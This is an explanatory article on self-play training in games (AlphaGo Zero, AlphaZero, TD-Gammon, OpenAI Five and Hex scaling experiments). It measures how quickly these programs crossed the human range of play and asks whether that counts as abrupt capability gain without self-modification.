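# What self-play learning curves in games reveal about abrupt capability gains without self-modification

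## What is self-play, and what would count as an abrupt gain without self-modification?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against itself or its own earlier versions. The program starts with roughly random moves and adjusts itself after each game according to who won. It needs no record of expert games. The method became famous in October 2017, when *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules of the board game Go, and within days of starting training it was superhuman, meaning stronger than the best human players in ordinary games.

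AlphaGo Zero never rewrote its own code, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who expects very fast AI progress only once AI systems begin to redesign themselves. That is why people outside computer Go still argue about it. How strongly it counts against that view depends on what happened during training and on what "self-modification" and "abrupt" mean.

### Go and the Elo scale

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player captures an enemy chain by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board. The game ends when both players pass in turn. Each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and every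 empty point their stones surround. White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups of stones will survive. If a group surrounds only one empty point, called an eye, the opponent can fill all the liberties on the outside, then play into the eye and capture the whole group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once, and a stone played into either eye has no liberties and captures nothing. Players call the safe group alive and the doomed one dead, and strong players usually agree on which is which long before any capture. This judgment is hard to program. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives figures of about 250 moves to choose from in a typical position and 10^170 possible positions. Programmers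 never found a good rule of thumb for estimating territory, and the methods that had worked in chess produced only amateur play.

To plot strength against time one needs a number for strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A stands D points above player B, A's expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

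E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91. The international chess federation (FIDE) offers this formula as a close approximation in *Some comments on the Rating system*. The official table in its regulations (FIDE, 2023) gives 0.92 for a 400-point lead because it uses a slightly different curve.

Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line on an Elo chart means the odds grow exponentially. The human range, from beginner to champion, is wide on this scale. FIDE publishes no chess rating below 1400, and the best players are rated above 2800, so even the published part of the range corresponds to odds of more than 3,000 to one.

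Ratings hold only within the pool of players that produced them. Silver and colleagues added the results of earlier AlphaGo versions against two human professionals, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, to their calculation, because a pool made up only of AlphaGo versions gave unrealistically high numbers. (Their printed formula has the base e where the Elo scale has 10, which would make a 200-point lead worth only 62 percent. Their own gloss, a 75 percent chance of winning, fits base 10.)

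### One round of training in AlphaGo Zero

At the centre of the program is a neural network, a large adjustable function with weights θ. It takes a board position s, together with the few positions before it, and returns two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

Here p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each intersection and one for passing, and it serves as a first suggestion of where to play. The number v estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Researchers call p the policy and v the value. At the start of training the weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

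The program could simply play the move with the highest probability. Instead it looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the largest value of Q + U. Q is the average of all the evaluations found so far beneath that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

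U = c · P · √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N).

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already gone through it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior probability and few visits has a large bonus. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the choice of move depends mainly on the average Q. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search averages the resulting v into the Q of every move along the path. Older Go programs evaluated such positions by playing the game out with fast, often partly random moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero uses only the network.

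The program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π. If 70 percent of the simulations went through a move, π gave that move a probability of 0.7. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program drew its move at random from π to vary the games. After that, it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search had some chance of exploring even moves to which the network gave very low probabilities.

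At the end of the game the rules of Go determine the winner. Every position in the game then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The record of a game is thus a list of triples (s, π, z), and training consists of changing θ so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p are close to the search's probabilities π. The third penalises large weights, which keeps the network from memorising individual games. Its c is a small constant, unrelated to the c in the search rule. The network was trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step used 2,048 positions from the most recent 500,000 games.

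After every 1,000 such steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55 percent, a lead of only about 35 Elo points, it replaced that network and generated the next 25,000 games. *AlphaGo Zero*, a plain-language account by Silver and Hassabis (2017), says that each iteration improves the system "by a small amount".

A successor, AlphaZero, applied nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped the 55 percent test and continuously updated a single network while it generated the games. They also changed v to estimate the expected result, so that draws could count, and stopped using the symmetries of the Go board, which chess lacks.

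The toy example below shows what one update does in a position with three legal moves. The values are invented, and c in the search rule is set to 1.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prior p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average value Q found by search | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Visits out of 1,600 | about 320 | about 1,120 | about 160 |
| Target π | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Suppose the first 100 simulations follow the priors and split 50, 30 and 20. The bonus U is then almost the same for all three moves, just under 0.1, so the next simulation goes to B, which has the best average. B keeps getting visits until its bonus has shrunk enough for A and C to catch up. From then on, the search keeps the three sums Q + U level at about 0.16. The network gave A the highest prior, but the search clearly recommends B on the basis of a small lead in average value, 0.05 on a scale from −1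 to 1.

The policy term of the loss, −π·log p, is 1.14 before the update and would fall to 0.80 if p matched π exactly. Gradient descent changes each move's score in proportion to the gap between π and p, so for every 0.4 units that B's score rises, A's falls by 0.3 and C's by 0.1. A moderate step would change the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to roughly 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19. The update also moves the value v toward the result of the game. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the squared error is 0.81, and the update raises v. One result is weak evidence, since a player can win after a bad move, but over many similar positions v drifts toward the average outcome.

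The program uses the same weights for every position rather than storing a separate rule for each, so the change that makes B more likely here also makes similar moves more likely in positions it has never encountered.

### Why the loop compounds

The next search of the toy position starts from better priors. If the network had learned the target exactly and the three averages stayed the same, a second search of 1,600 simulations would put about 89 percent of its visits on B. The simulations that no longer go to A and C would explore the replies to B instead. The network that evaluates the ends of those lines has also learned from more finished games since the first search, so the averages become more reliable. A better network makes the same amount of search stronger, and the stronger search produces better targets for training the network further.

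Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) published essentially this loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, and called it Expert Iteration. The search is the expert, which is strong but slow. The network is the apprentice, which imitates the expert and is fast enough to guide the next search. In their analysis, the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. Progress stalls if the search stops finding improvements or the network is too small to learn them.

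They also measured single turns of the loop on a 9 × 9 board of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A network that had learned to imitate a plain tree search of 10,000 simulations played about as well as the search itself, winning 87 of 162 games without looking ahead. When they used that network to guide the search, the guided search beat the plain one in 97 percent of games, a gain of about 600 points by the Elo formula. The network halved the search's speed, so a fair comparison is a plain search with twice as many simulations, which won only 56 percent of games against the original, a gain of about 42 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the network had learned, and extra search could have provided very little of it.

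The same experiments help explain why the target is a set of visit shares instead of the single best move. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on each kind of target. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 percent, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. When two moves are nearly equally good, training on visit shares penalizes the network only lightly for confusing them, so it learns to be accurate on the decisions that matter. Researchers still use the scheme well outside board games. For example, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) builds on the same expert and apprentice, with the same Q + U rule.

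Self-play can also compound errors. If move B looks good only because the search is too shallow to find its refutation, the update still raises B's probability. The game result z can correct this error because it comes from the rules of the game rather than the network's evaluation. But this works only if the refutation is played in actual games, and in self-play the only opponent has the same blind spot.

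Self-play feedback can also do without a search to imitate. The early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, built around a small network that estimates the expected outcome Y of a position. For each move the program scored every legal option and took the best. After each move it changed its weights w by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

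If the estimate rises from one position to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the rule raises it. The rule also corrects the estimates before that one, by amounts that shrink by a factor of λ (between 0 and 1) with each step back, while α sets the overall size of the corrections. The program therefore learned by comparing its own successive estimates, except at the end of the game, when it compared its last estimate with the actual result.

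A TD-Gammon network with 40 hidden units, starting from random weights and given only the raw board as input, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games of self-play. This matched Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games using hand-made features. When Tesauro added those features to TD-Gammon, it became much stronger. Version 2.1, which also looked two plies ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The best TD-Gammon therefore combined self-play with human knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge beyond the rules and the geometry of the board.

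It is unclear how much credit this particular learning rule deserves. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair produced a competitive backgammon player by simple hill-climbing. They tried changes to a champion network and kept those that did better in play, without using temporal-difference learning or gradients. The combination of backgammon and self-play seems to make learning easy, and Tesauro gave a plausible explanation. Dice force the program into varied positions and ensure that even random games end. Without them, he warned, a program might explore a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself, as had already happened in checkers and Go. He expected deterministic games to need an outside source of noise. AlphaGo Zero gets this noise from random numbers mixed into its priors and random draws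 in the opening.

### Where self-modification begins

During a training run, everything that AlphaGo Zero learned went into θ. People chose the rest: the loss, the learning-rate schedule, the network layout, the Q + U rule, the 1,600 simulations and the 55 percent test. The rule that turned games into weight changes stayed the same throughout the run. The program could not build itself a deeper network. When the DeepMind team wanted one twice as deep, they built it and started again from random weights.

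For the argument about AI, self-modification means a system redesigning its own learning algorithm, architecture or code. AlphaGo Zero does not do this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. AlphaGo Zero belongs on the middle level, where a system improves its performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and returns must eventually diminish. The top level is for systems that improve their own ability to improve.

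One can fairly object that this line is blurred. A network's weights are in effect a program, and changing them changes what the program does. In AlphaGo Zero the new weights also steer the search that produces the next training targets, so part of the process that improves the network gets better during training. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) judges candidates for recursive self-improvement by whether a change they retain alters how the next improvement comes about. Taken literally, AlphaGo Zero meets this test. Silver and colleagues also used an optimisation program, rather than manual tuning, to choose the constants of the tree search. For the larger run, they had the program choose them again using the network from the smaller run.

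Newer systems make the distinction even less clear. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes edits to its own weights, and each accepted edit changes the model that writes the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the examples in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), is a coding agent that modifies its own code, keeps an archive of versions, and builds new ones from them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) analyses the reverse of AlphaGo Zero, agents whose weights are frozen while the code around them can be revised.

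The objection shows that self-modification is a matter of degree, but AlphaGo Zero still ranks low. The same survey classes a system as only a precursor if its outer rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay largely fixed, and AlphaGo Zero's stayed entirely fixed within a run. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development. AlphaGo Zero's tree search is local improvement, because it improves one decision and is then discarded. The weight update is persistent adaptation, because it carries the benefit into later games. AlphaGo Zero lacks recursive development, which is a change to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. The tuning of the search constants comes closest, but people decided what to tune, by what measure, and when.

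A practical test for self-modification is whether someone could have written down the system's complete learning rule before the run. AlphaGo Zero's rule fits on a page. An agent that edits its own code fails the test, because its later learning rule depends on edits nobody has seen yet. The self-play programs are therefore good evidence about how fast a system can improve under a fixed learning rule, but only indirect evidence about what happens when the rule itself starts to change.

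### Abrupt by which clock?

An abrupt gain is a rise in skill across much of the human range that is fast by a stated measure of time. "Abrupt" means nothing unless the measure is stated, because the same rise can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

AlphaGo Zero learned very fast when measured in hours, taking a day and a half to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. But training time depends on how many machines are used. AlphaZero passed the best chess program after four hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do those 20,000 chip-hours of work. Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaZero's strength against training steps, a measure that does not shrink when hardware is added. The learning looks even slower when counted in games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day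 run, which would take a person playing ten a day over 1,300 years.

Progress can also be measured in calendar time. Go programs had been stuck around strong amateur level for years, as Plaat recalls, and experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away when AlphaGo arrived. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, a comment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, says it took "over two years" to go from programs that could not challenge a professional to programs far better than any human.

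In the two years between the match against Fan Hui in October 2015 and the publication of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind team merged two networks into one, changed the architecture, stopped training on human games and simplified the search. A curve of playing strength against calendar time therefore combines gains from self-play with gains from engineering. A curve against training hours isolates the gains from self-play, but it starts after the engineers had finished, so it leaves out the years it took them to find a method that worked.

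## How quickly did self-play programs pass the best human players?

Between October 2015 and October 2017, DeepMind's Go programs went from beating a European champion to far outplaying the best professionals. AlphaGo Zero has no published record against people, because Silver and colleagues tested it only against other programs. The case for calling it superhuman depends on the results of three earlier versions of AlphaGo that played professionals. All three learned first from human games and then through self-play.

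| Version | Result | Date | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat leading professionals 60–0 online | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | October 2017 (publication) | 5,185 |

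The ratings come from a tournament played at five seconds per move, but they fit the results of slower matches well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts a score of 87 percent, and it scored 89 percent in their slower match. Using the ratings to compare the programs with humans assumes, as the Elo system does, that strength against one opponent carries over to others. That assumption seems safe enough here for ordinary games, since Master had already won all 60 of its games against top professionals.

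### AlphaGo Zero's three days

The shorter of the two published runs lasted about three days, without human intervention. Silver and colleagues published sample games from three points in the run. After 3 hours the program captured stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death, territory, and influence, which is the effect stones have on distant parts of the board. The game from hour 70, which White won by half a point, has several simultaneous battles and a complicated ko fight, a contest over a point where the players could recapture each other's stones forever if the rules allowed it.

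These descriptions are of single games, so they indicate the program's level only roughly. The program also learned things in a different order from people. A ladder is a chase across the board in which the attacker repeatedly reduces the fleeing chain to one liberty. Human players learn to read ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. "Beginner level at 3 hours" is therefore a fair summary of how the program played, although a human beginner would have known some things, such as ladders, that the program had not yet learned.

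After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's rating passed that of AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months. AlphaGo Zero had probably passed Lee Sedol somewhat earlier, since AlphaGo Lee had beaten him 4–1. That score corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, although five games are too few to measure the gap reliably.

After AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours and played 4.9 million games against itself, DeepMind matched it against AlphaGo Lee, the exact version that had played in Seoul. Each player had two hours of thinking time, as in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

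Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

The longer run, with the deeper network, took about 40 days and 29 million games, roughly thirteen times as long and six times as many games as the short run. It produced the version in the table, which beat Master, the strongest existing Go player. The figure of three days for AlphaGo Zero applies only to its victory over AlphaGo Lee.

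### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

Two months later, AlphaZero was even faster. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues reported that it passed Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after 4 hours. It passed the shogi champion Elmo in under 2 hours and AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so AlphaZero must have gone through the whole human range in chess in less than 4 hours.

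The order of the results changes if we count games instead of hours. The last column below estimates how many games each program had played when it passed its rival, assuming self-play kept pace with training throughout the run.

| Program and game | Rival | Training time | Self-play games by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | about 2.5 million |
| AlphaZero, Go (2017 paper) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | about 5 million |
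| AlphaZero, Go (2018 paper) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | about 15 million |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | about 4 million |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | about 19 million |

AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in less than a quarter of the time AlphaGo Zero had needed, because it trained with 5,000 TPUs. Measured in games, however, it learned more slowly, needing about twice as many to reach that level. This was partly because it could not use the symmetries of the board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training positions for every one it played. AlphaZero also searched half as much on each move, with 800 simulations against AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

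The two rows for AlphaZero in Go come from successive versions of the same research. The final paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, appeared in *Science* in December 2018. The chess and shogi times stayed almost the same, but the time for Go rose from 8 hours to 30, and the full run grew from 34 hours to 13 days. Hiroshi Yamashita asked on the Computer-go mailing list whether the change was a typing error. He added that training games had increased from 21 million to 140 million, while training steps had stayed at 700,000.

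The figures from each year are too consistent with each other for the difference to be a typing error. In the 2018 paper, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee at step 74,000 after 30 hours, which is close to the pace implied by 700,000 steps in 13 days. The 2017 figures, step 165,000 after 8 hours and 700,000 steps in 34 hours, also agree. The 2018 figures look like they come from a new run with far more games per training step. Whether the same method was faster the second time depends on the unit, because the new run passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps but needed about three times as many games and almost four times as many hours.

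For their 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch several times and got similar performance in every run, so luck does not explain how quickly it improved.

### The disputed match with Stockfish

The 2017 paper also reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Chess players were impressed, but several distrusted the match conditions. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Doggers collected reactions from eight grandmasters and Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers.

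Romstad had four complaints about the match. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not use its code for spending extra time on positions that deserve it. The version was a year old. It ran on 64 threads, or parallel streams of computation, far more than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, the memory where a chess program stores positions it has already examined, was much too small for that many threads. Romstad believed there would have been far more draws under more normal conditions. He also called the "4 hours of learning" highly misleading, given the hardware used.

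The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero played the match on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his own laptop. This confuses training with play. The 5,000 TPUs generated the training games, but AlphaZero played the match on a single machine with four. Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, rated each of those four chips as roughly equal to a graphics card that then cost $1,200. Still, Romstad described the whole comparison as one of "apples to orangutans", and nobody can make the hardware strictly equal, because Stockfish cannot use such chips and AlphaZero depends on them.

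For the *Science* paper, DeepMind repeated the match over 1,000 games and addressed most of the objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran 44 threads on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, adds that Stockfish had a 32-gigabyte hash table, up from the 1 gigabyte listed in the 2017 paper, and could look up perfect play in endgames with few pieces. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

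Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 percent in the second match. AlphaZero's score fell from 64 percent to about 57, which reduced its lead by the Elo formula from about 100 points to about 52. The matches differed in other ways too, and draws compress Elo differences in chess, but the conditions of the first match do seem to have exaggerated AlphaZero's lead. AlphaZero was still the stronger program under the new conditions.

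AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish by almost the same margin. A version with a strong library of opening moves won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played black, but it lost the match. AlphaZero still outscored Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and fell behind only when Stockfish had 30 times as much time.

The rematch could not settle the complaint about the four hours, because that complaint is about training, and DeepMind trained the new version on the same number of game-generating chips. Romstad's point is still valid, but it has little bearing on whether AlphaZero was better than Stockfish. Critics at the time often treated the two questions as one.

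### Ten months of Dota 2

Self-play took much longer in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight in real time to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five, a program from OpenAI, played all five heroes of a team. A neural network chose its actions directly, without tree search. The program learned by playing mostly against its current self and partly against older versions.

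OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program from June 2018 to April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In August 2018, after less than two months of training, the program lost two games to professional teams at The International, the game's main tournament. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. By then it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI.

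OG lost under a restriction that allowed only 17 heroes, whereas human teams normally choose from 117. The program had practised this reduced version of the game for months, but human professionals do not usually play it.

Days later OpenAI opened the program to the public for a long weekend. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent of the games. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. These games are much better evidence of its reliability than the two against OG, though most of the opponents were far weaker than OG.

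During the ten months of training, the team changed the network, the code and the game itself more than twenty times. Each time, they transferred what the program had learned to the new set-up so that it didn't have to start again. To find out how these changes had affected training, they later trained a new version, Rerun, from scratch in the final set-up. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the original run's computation, and it won 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

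Rerun offers a rare chance to compare training time with development time within one project. Judged by Rerun alone, self-play took two months to pass the world champions in Dota. But the developers needed ten months to arrive at the set-up Rerun used, not counting their work before June 2018. For AlphaGo Zero, only the equivalent of Rerun's training time is public.

### Hours, years and decades

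Progress in Go looks very different when measured in calendar time. AI Impacts, a project that researches the long-term future of AI, has estimated how long programs took to cross the human range in several games. The table lists these estimates alongside the training time and the two years of the AlphaGo project.

| What is timed | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go: one training run | random play | past AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours |
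| Go: the AlphaGo project | match with Fan Hui, October 2015 | AlphaGo Zero published, October 2017 | 2 years |
| Go: all programs | beginner, before 1987 | superhuman, 2017 | more than 30 years |
| Chess: all programs | beginner, 1957 | superhuman, 2006 | about 49 years |
| StarCraft: all programs | beginner, 1998 | high professional, 2018 | about 21 years |

The 30-year and 36-hour periods both cover the rise from beginner to superhuman play in Go, but the first is more than 7,000 times as long. The two-year period covers a smaller part of that range, from near the top of human ability to far above it, because AlphaGo Fan could already beat a professional in October 2015.

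The 30-year figure is a rough minimum. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses informed guesses to date when programs reached beginner level, including some by David Fotland, who wrote a successful early Go program. Fotland warned that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace found signs that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 but could not establish when. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the true figure could be well above 30 years.

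The end date is more certain. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but winning one short match does not prove that a program is better overall. Grace points out that AlphaGo Zero later beat the earlier version in 89 games out of 100. If the earlier version could have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should have won more than half, because odds multiply on the Elo scale, and odds of 11 to 89 times odds of 89 to 11 are even. This argument also assumes that strength carries over between opponents, but the margin is wide enough that 2017 is hard to dispute as the latest plausible date. Using March 2016, when Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, would hardly change the total.

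For chess, the start date is the least certain part of the estimate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes it from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program at about 800 Elo in 1957. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 Elo in about 1950. The end date depends on the criterion. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the program on Moravec's graph. AI Impacts preferred 2006, when a program's rating on the Swedish list of chess computers first exceeded the highest human rating. Comparing ratings from two different pools of players is risky, but an error of a few years matters little over a span of decades.

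The StarCraft figure is the least secure of the three. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) started the count in 1998 because people who write StarCraft programs told him privately that a program could have beaten a novice that year without access to hidden information. He ended it in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, 5–0, but that match was in StarCraft II and the 1998 date is for the original game. The end point is also lower than in Go and chess, since MaNa was about 13th in one of that year's championship rankings and Korzekwa does not claim that AlphaStar was better than every human. The result also depends on whether a program is allowed to issue commands faster than human hands can.

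Even allowing for large errors, these figures are still decades. But they measure how long researchers took to find good methods, while the 36 hours is how long one of those methods took to run. Most of the programs in the long histories of Go and chess did not learn by self-play. Programmers wrote their rules by hand and improved them from year to year, and faster computers also made the programs stronger.

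A recent experiment with old hardware shows how much chess strength depended on finding the right methods. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, adapted today's Stockfish to a desktop computer of the kind sold in 1996, with a 200 MHz processor and 64 megabytes of memory. It reached about 3,180 Elo at 30 seconds per move, and Carlini extrapolates to about 3,300 at tournament speed. Kasparov's rating was just under 2,800. A machine that some offices already owned was therefore fast enough to beat the world champion with the right software. The result does not show that only knowledge was missing, because modern Stockfish judges positions with a small neural network that its developers trained on computers far more powerful than any available in 1996.

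### What the training hours omit

The best-known human contribution to AlphaGo Zero is its method, much of which was older than DeepMind's project. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, calls the original AlphaGo a combination of fairly standard pieces. Go programs had used Monte Carlo tree search since the 2000s, the type of network came from image recognition, and the rule that improved the first policy through self-play was a basic textbook one. DeepMind combined these pieces at very large scale, with a lot of careful engineering.

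The original AlphaGo also depended on people more directly, because it began by imitating about 30 million moves by strong human players. According to Dean, the resulting policy, playing without any search, won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, an existing Go program. After more than a million games of self-play, it won 85 percent. The team could drop the human moves in AlphaGo Zero only after seeing that this kind of network could learn Go.

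DeepMind moved gradually from human games to self-play. AlphaGo Lee already learned to judge positions from AlphaGo's own games, and DeepMind repeated that step several times, which Silver and colleagues describe as a first move towards AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master then used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design, but also human games and hand-made features. Master was beating professionals in January 2017, so the algorithm was working at a superhuman level at least nine months before the public heard of AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go in three days.

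Others had tried self-play in Go long before. NeuroGo, a program from 1996, used a network designed around expert ideas about how stones connect and make eyes. RLGO, which David Silver and two colleagues described in 2012, learned a value for every possible 3 × 3 pattern of stones. Both programs trained by playing against themselves and stayed at a weak amateur level. Extrapolating from either would have suggested that self-play did not work in Go.

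Chess had a similar but less discouraging history. Meep, a program that started from random weights and trained by self-play, won 13 of 15 games against human players of international master strength. Giraffe, another self-play program, reached about the same level in 2015. But both relied on features that people had designed for chess, and neither came near the best conventional programs. Counting these programs along with AlphaZero makes the success rate of self-play look much lower.

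Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero before the published runs. They mention a preliminary run, whose network they used to tune the search, and a "previous run" that supplied the games for their comparison of network designs. They do not give a total number of runs or describe any that failed. Such trials are normal in research, but the 36 hours covers only training with a method that already worked. The time spent getting it to work is unknown.

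Finally, AlphaGo Zero played many training games in parallel. In his lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimates that its three days of training contained about eight years of thinking time, the equivalent of about 1,000 games running at once. His estimate implies about 130 moves per game, and at 200 moves the total would be closer to twelve years. On the eight-year estimate, a program that played its training games one after another at the same speed would have needed about four years to catch up with AlphaGo Lee.

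Four years is still far less than 30, and the games really were played in parallel, so a laboratory with the code and the chips could have the program in 36 hours. That figure is a poor guide to how soon a laboratory could have written the code itself.

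## Was the rise abrupt or smooth?

AlphaGo Zero learned quickly in wall-clock time, but its rating never jumped suddenly. Silver and colleagues plotted the rating against hours of training and reported that learning "progressed smoothly". They did not see the swings in strength or the forgetting that earlier work had suggested self-play might cause.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the same program differently, as a case where "small increases in training time led to large improvements in performance", followed by plateaus. Both descriptions can be true, because a smooth curve, meaning one without breaks, can still be very steep at first and nearly flat later.

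How smooth a curve looks also depends on which opponents the program plays. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source rebuild of AlphaZero's Go training at Facebook. The program became superhuman after nine days of training on 2,000 graphics processors. Its rating rose almost steadily when calculated from games between consecutive versions, but a tournament among all the sampled versions showed a loss of strength between training steps 300,000 and 400,000. Against fixed opponents, its win rate trended upward but fluctuated a great deal, even late in training. At least in this replication, the long-run trend was smooth, but strength varied from version to version.

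### Jones's experiments with Hex

Finding out whether smooth progress is typical requires many training runs. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues had used. Hex is suitable because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and networks from one layer of a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against each other. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards.

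Unusually, Jones's ratings measure how far each network falls short of perfect play. He set the zero point at the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. His best networks matched MoHex.

For each board, Jones took the best rating any network reached with a given amount of training compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these ratings are flat at first, at the level of random play, then climb in a nearly straight line and stop at zero, the rating for perfect play. The slope of the climb is about the same on every board, 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

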